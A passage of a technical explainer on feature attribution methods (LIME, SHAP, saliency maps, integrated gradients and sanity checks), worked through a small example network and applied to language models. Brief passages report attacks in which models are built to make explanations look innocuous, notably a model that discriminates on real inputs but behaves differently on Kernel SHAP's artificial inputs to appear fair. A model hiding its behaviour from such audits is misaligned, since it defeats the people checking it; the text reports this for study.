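| LORE | Fits a decision tree and extracts rules from it | Needs a genetic algorithm to generate the altered inputs |
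| Anchors | Looks for a rule that nearly always keeps the prediction the same | Hard to use when the output is complex |
| NDT-LIME | Uses a neural decision tree as the surrogate, for a closer fit | Takes more computation |

The result also depends on how the user divides the input into parts. If the user treats x1 and x2 in the example network as a single part, that part's coefficient is 1, x3's stays at 0.5, and the fit is perfect for every λ. But the user has to know, or guess, that x1 and x2 belong together. Some behaviour doesn't depend on any particular part. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a behaviour that no set of superpixels can explain.

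The user should check the surrogate's fit as well as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit from the altered copies and showing it alongside the explanation. Measuring it on new copies not used in the fitting is safer, since a surrogate with many coefficients can match a small sample by chance. Repeating the explanation with different random samples and several kernel widths shows how much the scores depend on those choices.

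A LIME result supports a claim about how well a particular linear model approximates the outputs within a particular sampling scheme. For the example network, one such claim is that a linear model with a coefficient of 0.5 for each input accounts for 75% of the variation in y over all eight combinations, weighted equally. A score of 0.5 for x1 means very little without the sampling scheme and the fit. Even a good fit supports no claim about inputs outside the sampling scheme, and Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that a developer can build a model so that such explanations look innocuous.

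### Explaining generated text

With a language model, LIME can treat every generated token as a separate classification, but this quickly gives too many scores to read. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives an example in which 8 input tokens and 6 output tokens produce 48 scores. A more practical approach is to remove whole sentences or passages from the input and measure the probability of a complete statement.

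ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does this with a version of LIME that weights every altered copy equally, as *TracLLM* (2025) points out. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the example network. Each copy leaves out half the sentences on average, so a sentence's score describes its effect when about half of the text is missing. The surrogate predicts log(p/(1−p)) instead of the probability p, because a linear model of p could predict values below 0 or above 1.

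Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences affect a given statement. Lasso suits this case because it sets most coefficients to zero, and when there were few runs to learn from, it predicted the outputs on held-out copies more accurately than ordinary regression. ContextCite can therefore work with 32 runs, though using up to 256 can improve the scores. The approach does less well on very long inputs, according to *TracLLM*. This may be because a random half of the text rarely contains everything an answer needs. If the answer depends on three passages together, only one copy in eight includes them all.

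The version of LIME that Rezaee and colleagues tested needed many more queries, 1,000 per prompt. On their accuracy test, it scored 0.149 for Llama 3.1 when it could use the model's probabilities, somewhat better than leave-one-out's 0.123. They also tested a version without probabilities, in which the model wrote a new response to each altered prompt and they measured how much it differed from the original response. That version scored 0.131, so LIME can work with a service that returns only text, but the user pays for 1,000 new responses to explain one prompt.

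Two recent variants reduce the number of calls. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes the text that a closed model has written and uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely that text is under each altered prompt. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores describe the smaller model's behaviour. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent alternatives to the input instead of deleting words, and uses only 20 of them per explanation. The altered inputs look more natural, but the scores also depend on which alternatives the second model writes.

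## SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) starts from a reference input, switches the features one at a time to their values in the input being explained, and records how much each switch changes the output. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. Lloyd Shapley proposed the averaging rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, and each member's share is called a Shapley value.

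The example network has three inputs, so there are six orders in which to go from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1):

| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

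Whichever of x1 and x2 comes first raises the output by 1, and the other then adds nothing. The three scores sum to 1.5, the difference between the output and the reference output. Leave-one-out measures only the change a feature makes when it comes last, so it gave x1 and x2 scores of zero.

The same average can be written as a sum over sets of features instead of orders:

```
φᵢ = Σ  |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!  ·  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
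```

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their original values and the other values come from the reference. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x1, the sets are the empty set, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding x1 raises the output by 1 for the empty set and for {x3}, and does not change it for the others, so the score of x1 is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5.

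### The properties behind the formula

Many other rules could divide 1.5 among three inputs. Lundberg and Lee argued for the Shapley value on the grounds that it is the only one with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the reference output add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is already missing from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall.

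Consistency is the least obvious of these, and some older methods lack it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give an example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Model A is a decision tree that returns a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for anyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10. An earlier method, Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Tree A splits on fever first and tree B on cough first. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, a patient with both gets these scores:

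| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas, model A | 20 | 40 |
| Saabas, model B | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP, model A | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP, model B | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in model B, yet its Saabas score drops from 40 to 25. This happens because Saabas uses only the order in which the tree splits on the inputs. SHAP avoids the problem by averaging over both orders.

The uniqueness claim holds only if one also requires symmetry, meaning that two features with identical effects get identical scores. Lundberg and Lee had believed that symmetry followed from the other properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a rule that always adds features in the same fixed order also has all three properties. For the example network, the order x1, x2, x3 gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.5.

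Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share credit as SHAP does. In one story, three men earned $5 because the best of them got five questions right, while the others got four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Across this story and another about a sickness score, the answers of 82 online workers agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. In the 2018 paper, 34 people divided the 60-point rise in risk in model A between fever and cough, and most often split it equally. These studies tested whether SHAP's explanations seem plausible to people who can see the whole model. They don't show that people read SHAP scores correctly when the model is hidden.

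### Computing the scores

The formula requires the model's output for every subset of features, and M features have 2^M subsets. That is 8 subsets for 3 features, about a million for 20, and more than 10^30 for 100. If the reference is a sample of 100 rows, the model must run 100 times for each subset.

A simple way around this is to pick orders at random. Each order takes M + 1 runs and gives one contribution for every feature. For the example network, a single order gives x3's exact score, while x1's score is an average of ones and zeros, with a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse removes this error in this example, because x1 comes before x2 in one order and after it in the other, so a single pair gives all three scores exactly.

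Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear surrogate model as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. An altered input that keeps k of the M features has the weight

```
π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]
```

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With ten features, an input that keeps one feature gets a weight of 0.1, and an input that keeps five gets 0.0014. Inputs that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing therefore count most. For k = 0 and k = M the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the reference and at the original input.

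In the example network, this regression gives 0.5 for each input. LIME with its widest kernel gave the same scores, but its surrogate was off by 0.25 when both inputs were 0 and when both were 1. With more redundancy, the scores differ too. If any one of three inputs were enough to make the output 1, SHAP would give each input 1/3 and equal-weight LIME would give each 1/4.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compared these estimators in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a review of 24 algorithms. On models with 10 and 79 features, Kernel SHAP converged fastest when each sampled subset was paired with its complement. On a model with 280 features, estimating each feature separately and using more runs for those whose contributions varied worked better. Most of the 280 features probably had little effect, so their scores settled quickly.

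Two other versions use the model's structure to save time. TreeSHAP works on decision trees and on models that add up many trees, such as random forests. It goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to list the subsets. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this cuts the computation from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

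Deep SHAP works on neural networks. For each unit, it divides the change in output from the reference by the change in input, then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers. In the example network, the sum going into h2 rises from −1 to 1 while its activation rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio for h1 is 1, so the score for x1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

Deep SHAP's scores can be wrong because they depend on how the network carries out the computation. The second network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x3), has the same outputs as the first network on all eight inputs, so its exact SHAP scores are also the same. But x2 − x1 is 0 at both (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), so the middle unit's input doesn't change between them. With the usual convention that ReLU's slope at zero is 0, Deep SHAP gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Sundararajan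 and Najmi found that the order of computation also affects the scores for a product of three inputs. x3 gets half the credit if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and a quarter if it multiplies x2 and x3 first.

| Version | Models | Access | Data besides the input | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | Any | Black-box | Reference input or sample | 2^M subsets per reference row | Exact |
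| Random orders | Any | Black-box | Reference input or sample | About M runs per order and reference row | Random error |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Black-box | Reference input or sample | One run per sampled subset and reference row | Random error |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Trees | Structure of the trees | Reference input or sample | Proportional to tree size and number of reference rows | Exact |
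| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Trees | Structure, with training counts at each branch | None | T·L·D² | Systematic error |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Weights and activations | Reference input or sample | Proportional to network size and number of reference rows | Systematic error |

### Filling in absent features

Even exactly computed scores may be wrong for the user's question, because they depend on what replaces the absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of replacement is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. There are three common options.

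The simplest way to fill in absent features is to use a single reference input, such as (0,0,0). The second is marginal filling, which takes the absent features from randomly chosen rows of a dataset, regardless of the present features. The third is conditional filling, which uses only rows that agree with the present features. Unlike marginal filling, it doesn't create impossible combinations of values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but because it is hard to compute, they replaced it with marginal filling, which is equivalent if the features are independent.

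Features are rarely independent. Suppose a fourth input, x4, is always an exact copy of x3, and the example network does not use it. The other three inputs are independent and are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The scores at (1,1,1,1) are:

| Absent features filled from | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference (0,0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
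| Conditional distribution | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The sums in the last two rows are smaller because the credits are now measured against the network's average output, which is 1. With conditional filling, x4 takes half of x3's credit because knowing x4 also means knowing x3, even though changing x4 never changes the output. With marginal filling, x4 gets nothing, but the calculation runs the network on inputs where x3 and x4 differ, which never happens in the data.

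The choice of a single reference input matters just as much. With (0,1,0) as the reference, x2 already has its original value, so it scores 0. Adding x1 changes nothing while x2 is on, so x1 also scores 0, and x3 scores 0.5. These scores account for the difference between the output of 1.5 and a baseline of 1, rather than the baseline of 0 used for the original scores.

A reference of all zeros can be arbitrary. In an example from the 2022 review by Chen and colleagues, a man's gender gets a score of 0 in a linear model if the data codes men as 0, and −10 if the data codes them as 1, though the two models are equivalent. Choosing the reference deliberately can make the scores more useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on anything they can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things they can change.

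### The dispute over marginal and conditional filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal filling is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input. Setting one input does not change the others, so their values should come from their marginal distribution. On this view, researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating conditional distributions more accurately made it worse.

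Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear models, in which marginal filling had much smaller errors. But they took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore show how far the two kinds of score can differ, without establishing which definition is better.

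Sundararajan and Najmi also found practical problems with conditional filling. If each value in a row appears in no other row, as can easily happen with precise measurements, any single value identifies the row. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so after averaging, all features have equal scores regardless of what the model does. Counting similar rows as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on the definition of "similar". In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, the other seven also got credit.

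*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither option works in general. With conditional filling, adding a redundant column can change the scores of *other* features. If the unused copy in the example above duplicates x2 instead of x3, the score of x1 falls from 0.125 to 0.083. With marginal filling, the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attack uses a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

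Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal score. This was almost bound to happen, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the effect of setting that feature to the average, but that effect is still what an applicant would want to know.

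Their second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores found more of those 40 genes than marginal scores did. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, and conditional scores helped by spreading the credit across the group. But switching to a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes had much the same effect. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

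The two sides are partly answering different questions. Marginal filling is the better choice for finding out what a model does with its inputs, provided the user checks how the model behaves on unnatural inputs. Conditional filling shows which features carry information about the output, and it can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute that is not among its inputs. In their 2022 review, Chen and colleagues add that correlated features cause the same difficulty for many other explanation methods, and even for ordinary regression coefficients. They also warn that conditional scores are hard to estimate and check because the true conditional distributions are almost never known.

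One attempt at a compromise, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), takes into account both the model's output and how probable the input is. A feature is then guaranteed a zero score only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it. However, the scores now add up to a difference in the product of the output and the input's probability density, instead of a difference in the output alone.

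### The objection from logic

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature while being nonzero for an irrelevant one. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction.

A model with two inputs, a and b, is enough to see this:

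| a, b | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

At (1,1) the output is 1, and a = 1 guarantees this whatever b is, so a is relevant and b is not. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 0 for a and −0.5 for b. Knowing that a = 1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 if b is unknown, and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if b is known to be 1. These two changes cancel out, which is why a scores 0.

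In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. They conclude that the scores can lead people to the wrong causes of a prediction, and they propose an alternative measure that is consistent with feature relevance.

The arithmetic is right, and a Shapley value was never meant to measure what guarantees a prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Changing the reference can also remove the conflict. With (0,1) as the reference, a scores 1 and b scores 0. Still, someone who reads a SHAP ranking as a list of what determined the decision can be wrong, and nothing in the scores shows the mistake. It is less clear how often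 this happens in real models, and Huang and Marques-Silva leave open how common such functions are.

A SHAP score supports a claim about a feature's average marginal contribution to one output, relative to one reference. In the example network, x1 contributes 0.5 on average at (1,1,1), relative to (0,0,0). Switching x1 only ever changes the output by 0 or 1, so this score doesn't mean that switching x1 off would lower the output by 0.5.

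Nor does a positive score mean that more of the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. At x = 1 the score is 2, but the output is already at its maximum and falls if x goes either way. Users do misread the scores, too: Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. (An impossibility theorem sets further limits on what SHAP scores can predict, which the comparison of attribution methods takes up.)

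### Interactions between features

A single score per feature can't show that x1 and x2 duplicate each other. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, split off the part of the output that depends on two features together. For a pair i and j and a set S of other features, the interaction is

```
v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)
```

The method averages this over all sets S, with Shapley-style weights, and splits the result equally between the two features. A feature's main effect is its SHAP score minus its shares of these interactions.

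For x1 and x2 in the example network, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, whether x3 is on or off. Each therefore has a main effect of 1, and their overlap subtracts 1. With 0.5 for x3, the total is again 1.5. This describes the network far better than three equal scores do. For trees with M features, the calculation takes about M times as long as ordinary TreeSHAP, because the algorithm runs twice for every feature, once with the feature present and once with it absent.

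Interactions matter a lot in text. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a score of 0, "not" a score of 0, "good" a score of 1 and "not good" a score of −1. The SHAP scores for "not good" are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", as if "good" made no difference. The interaction values are a main effect of 1 for "good", a main effect of 0 for "not", and −2 for the combination.

### SHAP on language models

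A long prompt has too many subsets to test them all. The 98-sentence text from the ContextCite example has about 3 × 10^29 subsets of sentences, and each one takes a run of a large model. Kernel SHAP and random orders can still estimate the scores, but with far fewer runs than precise scores would need. Without its Lasso penalty, ContextCite would approximate the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but gives every subset the same weight. Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total change in the output.

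Using fewer features also reduces computation. The SHAP software includes a method that arranges features in a hierarchy and divides the credit among groups before dividing it within them, which suits text made up of paragraphs, sentences and words. FastSHAP instead trains a separate model to predict the scores in one pass. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 review that this moves most of the computation to the initial training, but that the predicted scores are imperfect and vary between training runs.

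Filling in absent features is harder when the input is text. Deleting or masking words takes little compute, but it amounts to choosing a single reference. The method by Shilpika and colleagues does conditional filling for one token at a time, averaging over every token that could fill the slot. A language model gives the probability of a token only from the text before it, so they use Bayes' rule to account for the text after it too. Shapley values would require the same averaging for every subset of missing tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two missing tokens can be filled in 2.5 billion ways, so any practical version has to sample rather than compute exact conditional scores.

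Estimating interactions between sentences takes more runs of the model. Ninety-eight sentences form 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, too many to estimate separately from a few hundred runs. An estimate from so few runs is possible only if nearly all of the interactions are close to zero. That is plausible when a statement depends on two or three sentences, but much less so when the same fact appears throughout the text.

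## Saliency maps: how the output responds to small input changes

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP replace input features and rerun the model. A saliency map uses the gradient of the output instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps for image classifiers:

```
score of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|
```

S is the score of one class before softmax. A colour pixel has three numbers (red, green and blue), so its saliency is the largest absolute value among the three derivatives of S. The pixels with the highest saliency are those where the smallest change would affect the class score most.

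The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient is how much the output changes when that feature increases by one unit. A neural network isn't linear, but it behaves approximately like a linear function very close to any one input, and that function's coefficients are the network's gradient at that input.

A saliency map requires a differentiable model, white-box access to its gradients, and one input. One forward pass and one backward pass produce a score for every input feature, such as each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

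Saliency maps don't work on decision trees. If a tree approves applicants who earn more than 30,000, slightly raising or lowering the income of someone who earns 45,000 doesn't change the decision. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Random forests have the same problem because they average the outputs of many trees.

Gradients also depend on units. Suppose a loan model's output rises by 0.00001 per pound of income and 0.01 per year of age. Age scores a thousand times higher than income only because a year is a much bigger step than a pound. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which cancels the units. For a 40-year-old applicant who earns £30,000, income then scores 0.3 and age scores 0.4. In a linear model, this product is the feature's contribution to the output.

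Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects, using a network trained only on image labels. They used each map to start a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. Sensitive pixels therefore tend to lie on or near the object, though the segmentation also helped locate it.

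### Saturation and integrated gradients

At (1,1,1), the example network has the gradient (0, 0, 0.5). A small rise in x1 raises h1 and h2 equally, and the two cancel in the output. The same happens for x2. These scores match those from leave-one-out, but the zeros have different causes. The leave-one-out score for x1 is zero because x2 can replace it, while the gradient is zero because x1 + x2 is past the point where the output stops rising.

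This is called saturation, and it can happen with a single input too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

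```
IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα
```

For the example network, the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) consists of the points (α, α, α). While α is below 0.5, x1 + x2 is below 1 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). Above 0.5, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to the output of 1.5. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness, if the function is smooth enough along the line.

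In practice, software averages the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, and they recommend checking that the scores add up. With only three steps, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the example gives 1/3, 1/3 and 0.5. These sum to 1.17 instead of 1.5, so the user knows to take more steps.

The reference input should have an output near zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that it also contain no signal, as a black image does. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score is zero, but attributions computed against it would partly reflect the microscope. With a black reference, however, black pixels always score zero, as they do in leave-one-out.

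Integrated gradients gave the same scores as SHAP here, but the two methods can differ. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1,3), with a reference of (0,0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. SHAP gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

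They also argued that two networks with identical outputs always get identical scores, but this can fail where the gradient doesn't exist. For example, the larger of two inputs can be written as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) or as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The inputs are equal everywhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), so every point is at the kink of the ReLU. If the software sets the slope there to 0, as it usually does, the first formula gives all the credit to x1 and the second gives it all to x2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also reports counterexamples to their proofs that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties, and offers new proofs under different assumptions.

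Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a design flaw in a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target. They noticed that several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This happened because the network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them, which they confirmed by inspecting the architecture.

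### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Researchers have proposed many other changes to the gradient map. *Propagating Transparency* (Somani, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) compares about twenty gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are among the best known, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

SmoothGrad deals with the speckled look of gradient maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image by too little for people to see and found that a pixel's gradient fluctuated sharply along the way. Adding 0.001·sin(1000(x1 − 1)) to the output of the example network shows how this can happen. The added term never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it raises x1's gradient at (1,1,1) from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad removes such fluctuations by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

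Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input's range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by looking at whether the highlights fell on the object, so their evidence concerns plausibility more than faithfulness. As they acknowledge, the scattered pixels in a raw map might be important to the network. SmoothGrad also does little to correct for saturation. In the example network, 20% noise almost never brings x1 + x2 below 1, so x1 and x2 still score only about 0.0002.

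An ordinary backward pass through ReLU units blocks the signal at every unit that is off. Guided backpropagation (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014, *Striving for Simplicity*) also blocks it wherever the signal is negative, which removes the contribution of units that lower the output. The pictures are sharper, but the result is no longer a gradient. In the example network, h2 has a weight of −1 in the output, so the rule blocks the signal at h2 and gives x1 and x2 scores of 1 each. If that weight were −5, the output would drop from 1.5 to −2.5, but the scores would stay the same.

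Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where its pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels:

```
weight of feature map k = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions
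Grad-CAM map = ReLU( Σ weightₖ · Aᵏ )
```

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map. In the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid, which shows regions rather than individual pixels. It distinguishes between classes better than guided backpropagation. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog, while the two guided backpropagation maps look nearly identical. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two kinds of map to add fine detail.

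On VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5% in locating the main object, against 61.1% for gradient maps. But good localisation doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model, since a faithful map for the husky classifier that relied on snow would highlight the background and do badly on this test.

| Method | Change to the gradient map | Model it assumes | Forward and backward passes | Scores at (1,1,1) |
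|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Differentiable | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies by the input | Differentiable | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages along a line from a reference | Differentiable | 20–300 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages over noisy copies | Differentiable | About 50 | About 0, about 0, 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | Blocks negative signals | ReLU units | 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
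| Grad-CAM | Uses feature maps instead of pixels | Convolutional layers | 1, with a partial backward pass | Not applicable |

### Randomising the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, progressively from the output towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier. They also randomised each layer separately while the other layers kept their trained weights.

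For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't do better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially both when the model's weights were random and when it was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed with random weights, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit after training on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

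With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are random. Someone who looked only at the absolute values could easily mistake a map of a random network for a real explanation.

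Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That version used a rank correlation of absolute values and reported that integrated gradients hardly changed on handwritten digits. But nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and black pixels score zero for any network when the reference is black. These shared zeros alone produce a high correlation. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as when one image is multiplied by two sets of random numbers. Keeping the signs reduced it to zero. The later paper included signed comparisons, which revealed the mixed result.

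Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a sound method may highlight it for a random network. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks would differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. This disproves the claim that its maps never depend on the model. On ordinary photographs, however, a user can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything.

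Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. A method that returned pure noise would get nearly the best possible score, because two noise maps never resemble each other, so the test favours noisy maps such as raw gradients. Some similarity between the maps before and after randomization is also correct, because if the lower layers ignore part of an image, that part stays irrelevant whatever happens to the layers above. Some similarity also persists in the example network, where the gradient at (1,1,1) is (a + b, a + b, c) for any output weights a, b and c, so x1 and x2 always score the same.

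Binder and colleagues then compared the maps with the effect of replacing parts of an image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. The blurring test is also imperfect, because it creates unusual images. The randomisation test is still useful for finding maps that don't change at all, but a larger change doesn't mean a more faithful map.

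### Changing the map but not the prediction

A saliency map can change a great deal while the prediction stays the same. Adebayo et al. cite two attacks that exploit this, one by Ghorbani et al. and one by Kindermans et al.

Ghorbani and colleagues made tiny changes to images that changed the saliency map but not the predicted label. The example network has a similar weakness at (1,0,1), where x1 + x2 equals 1, the threshold above which h2 becomes active. Software that treats ReLU's slope as 0 when its input is 0 returns the gradient (1, 1, 0.5). Raising x2 by 0.01 changes the gradient to (0, 0, 0.5), while the output stays at 1.5.

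Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to compensate, so that its predictions didn't change. Suppose the example network's data uses 1 for "off" and 2 for "on", and the constants inside the units change to match. The input (1,1,1) becomes (2,2,2). The output is still 1.5 and the gradient is the same, but gradient × input now gives x3 a score of 1 instead of 0.5. Integrated gradients avoid the problem if the reference input moves by the same amount as the data.

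The gradient of a class score can also be wrong as an explanation of the class probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that someone can change these gradients almost at will without affecting any prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function to every score leaves the probabilities as they were:

```
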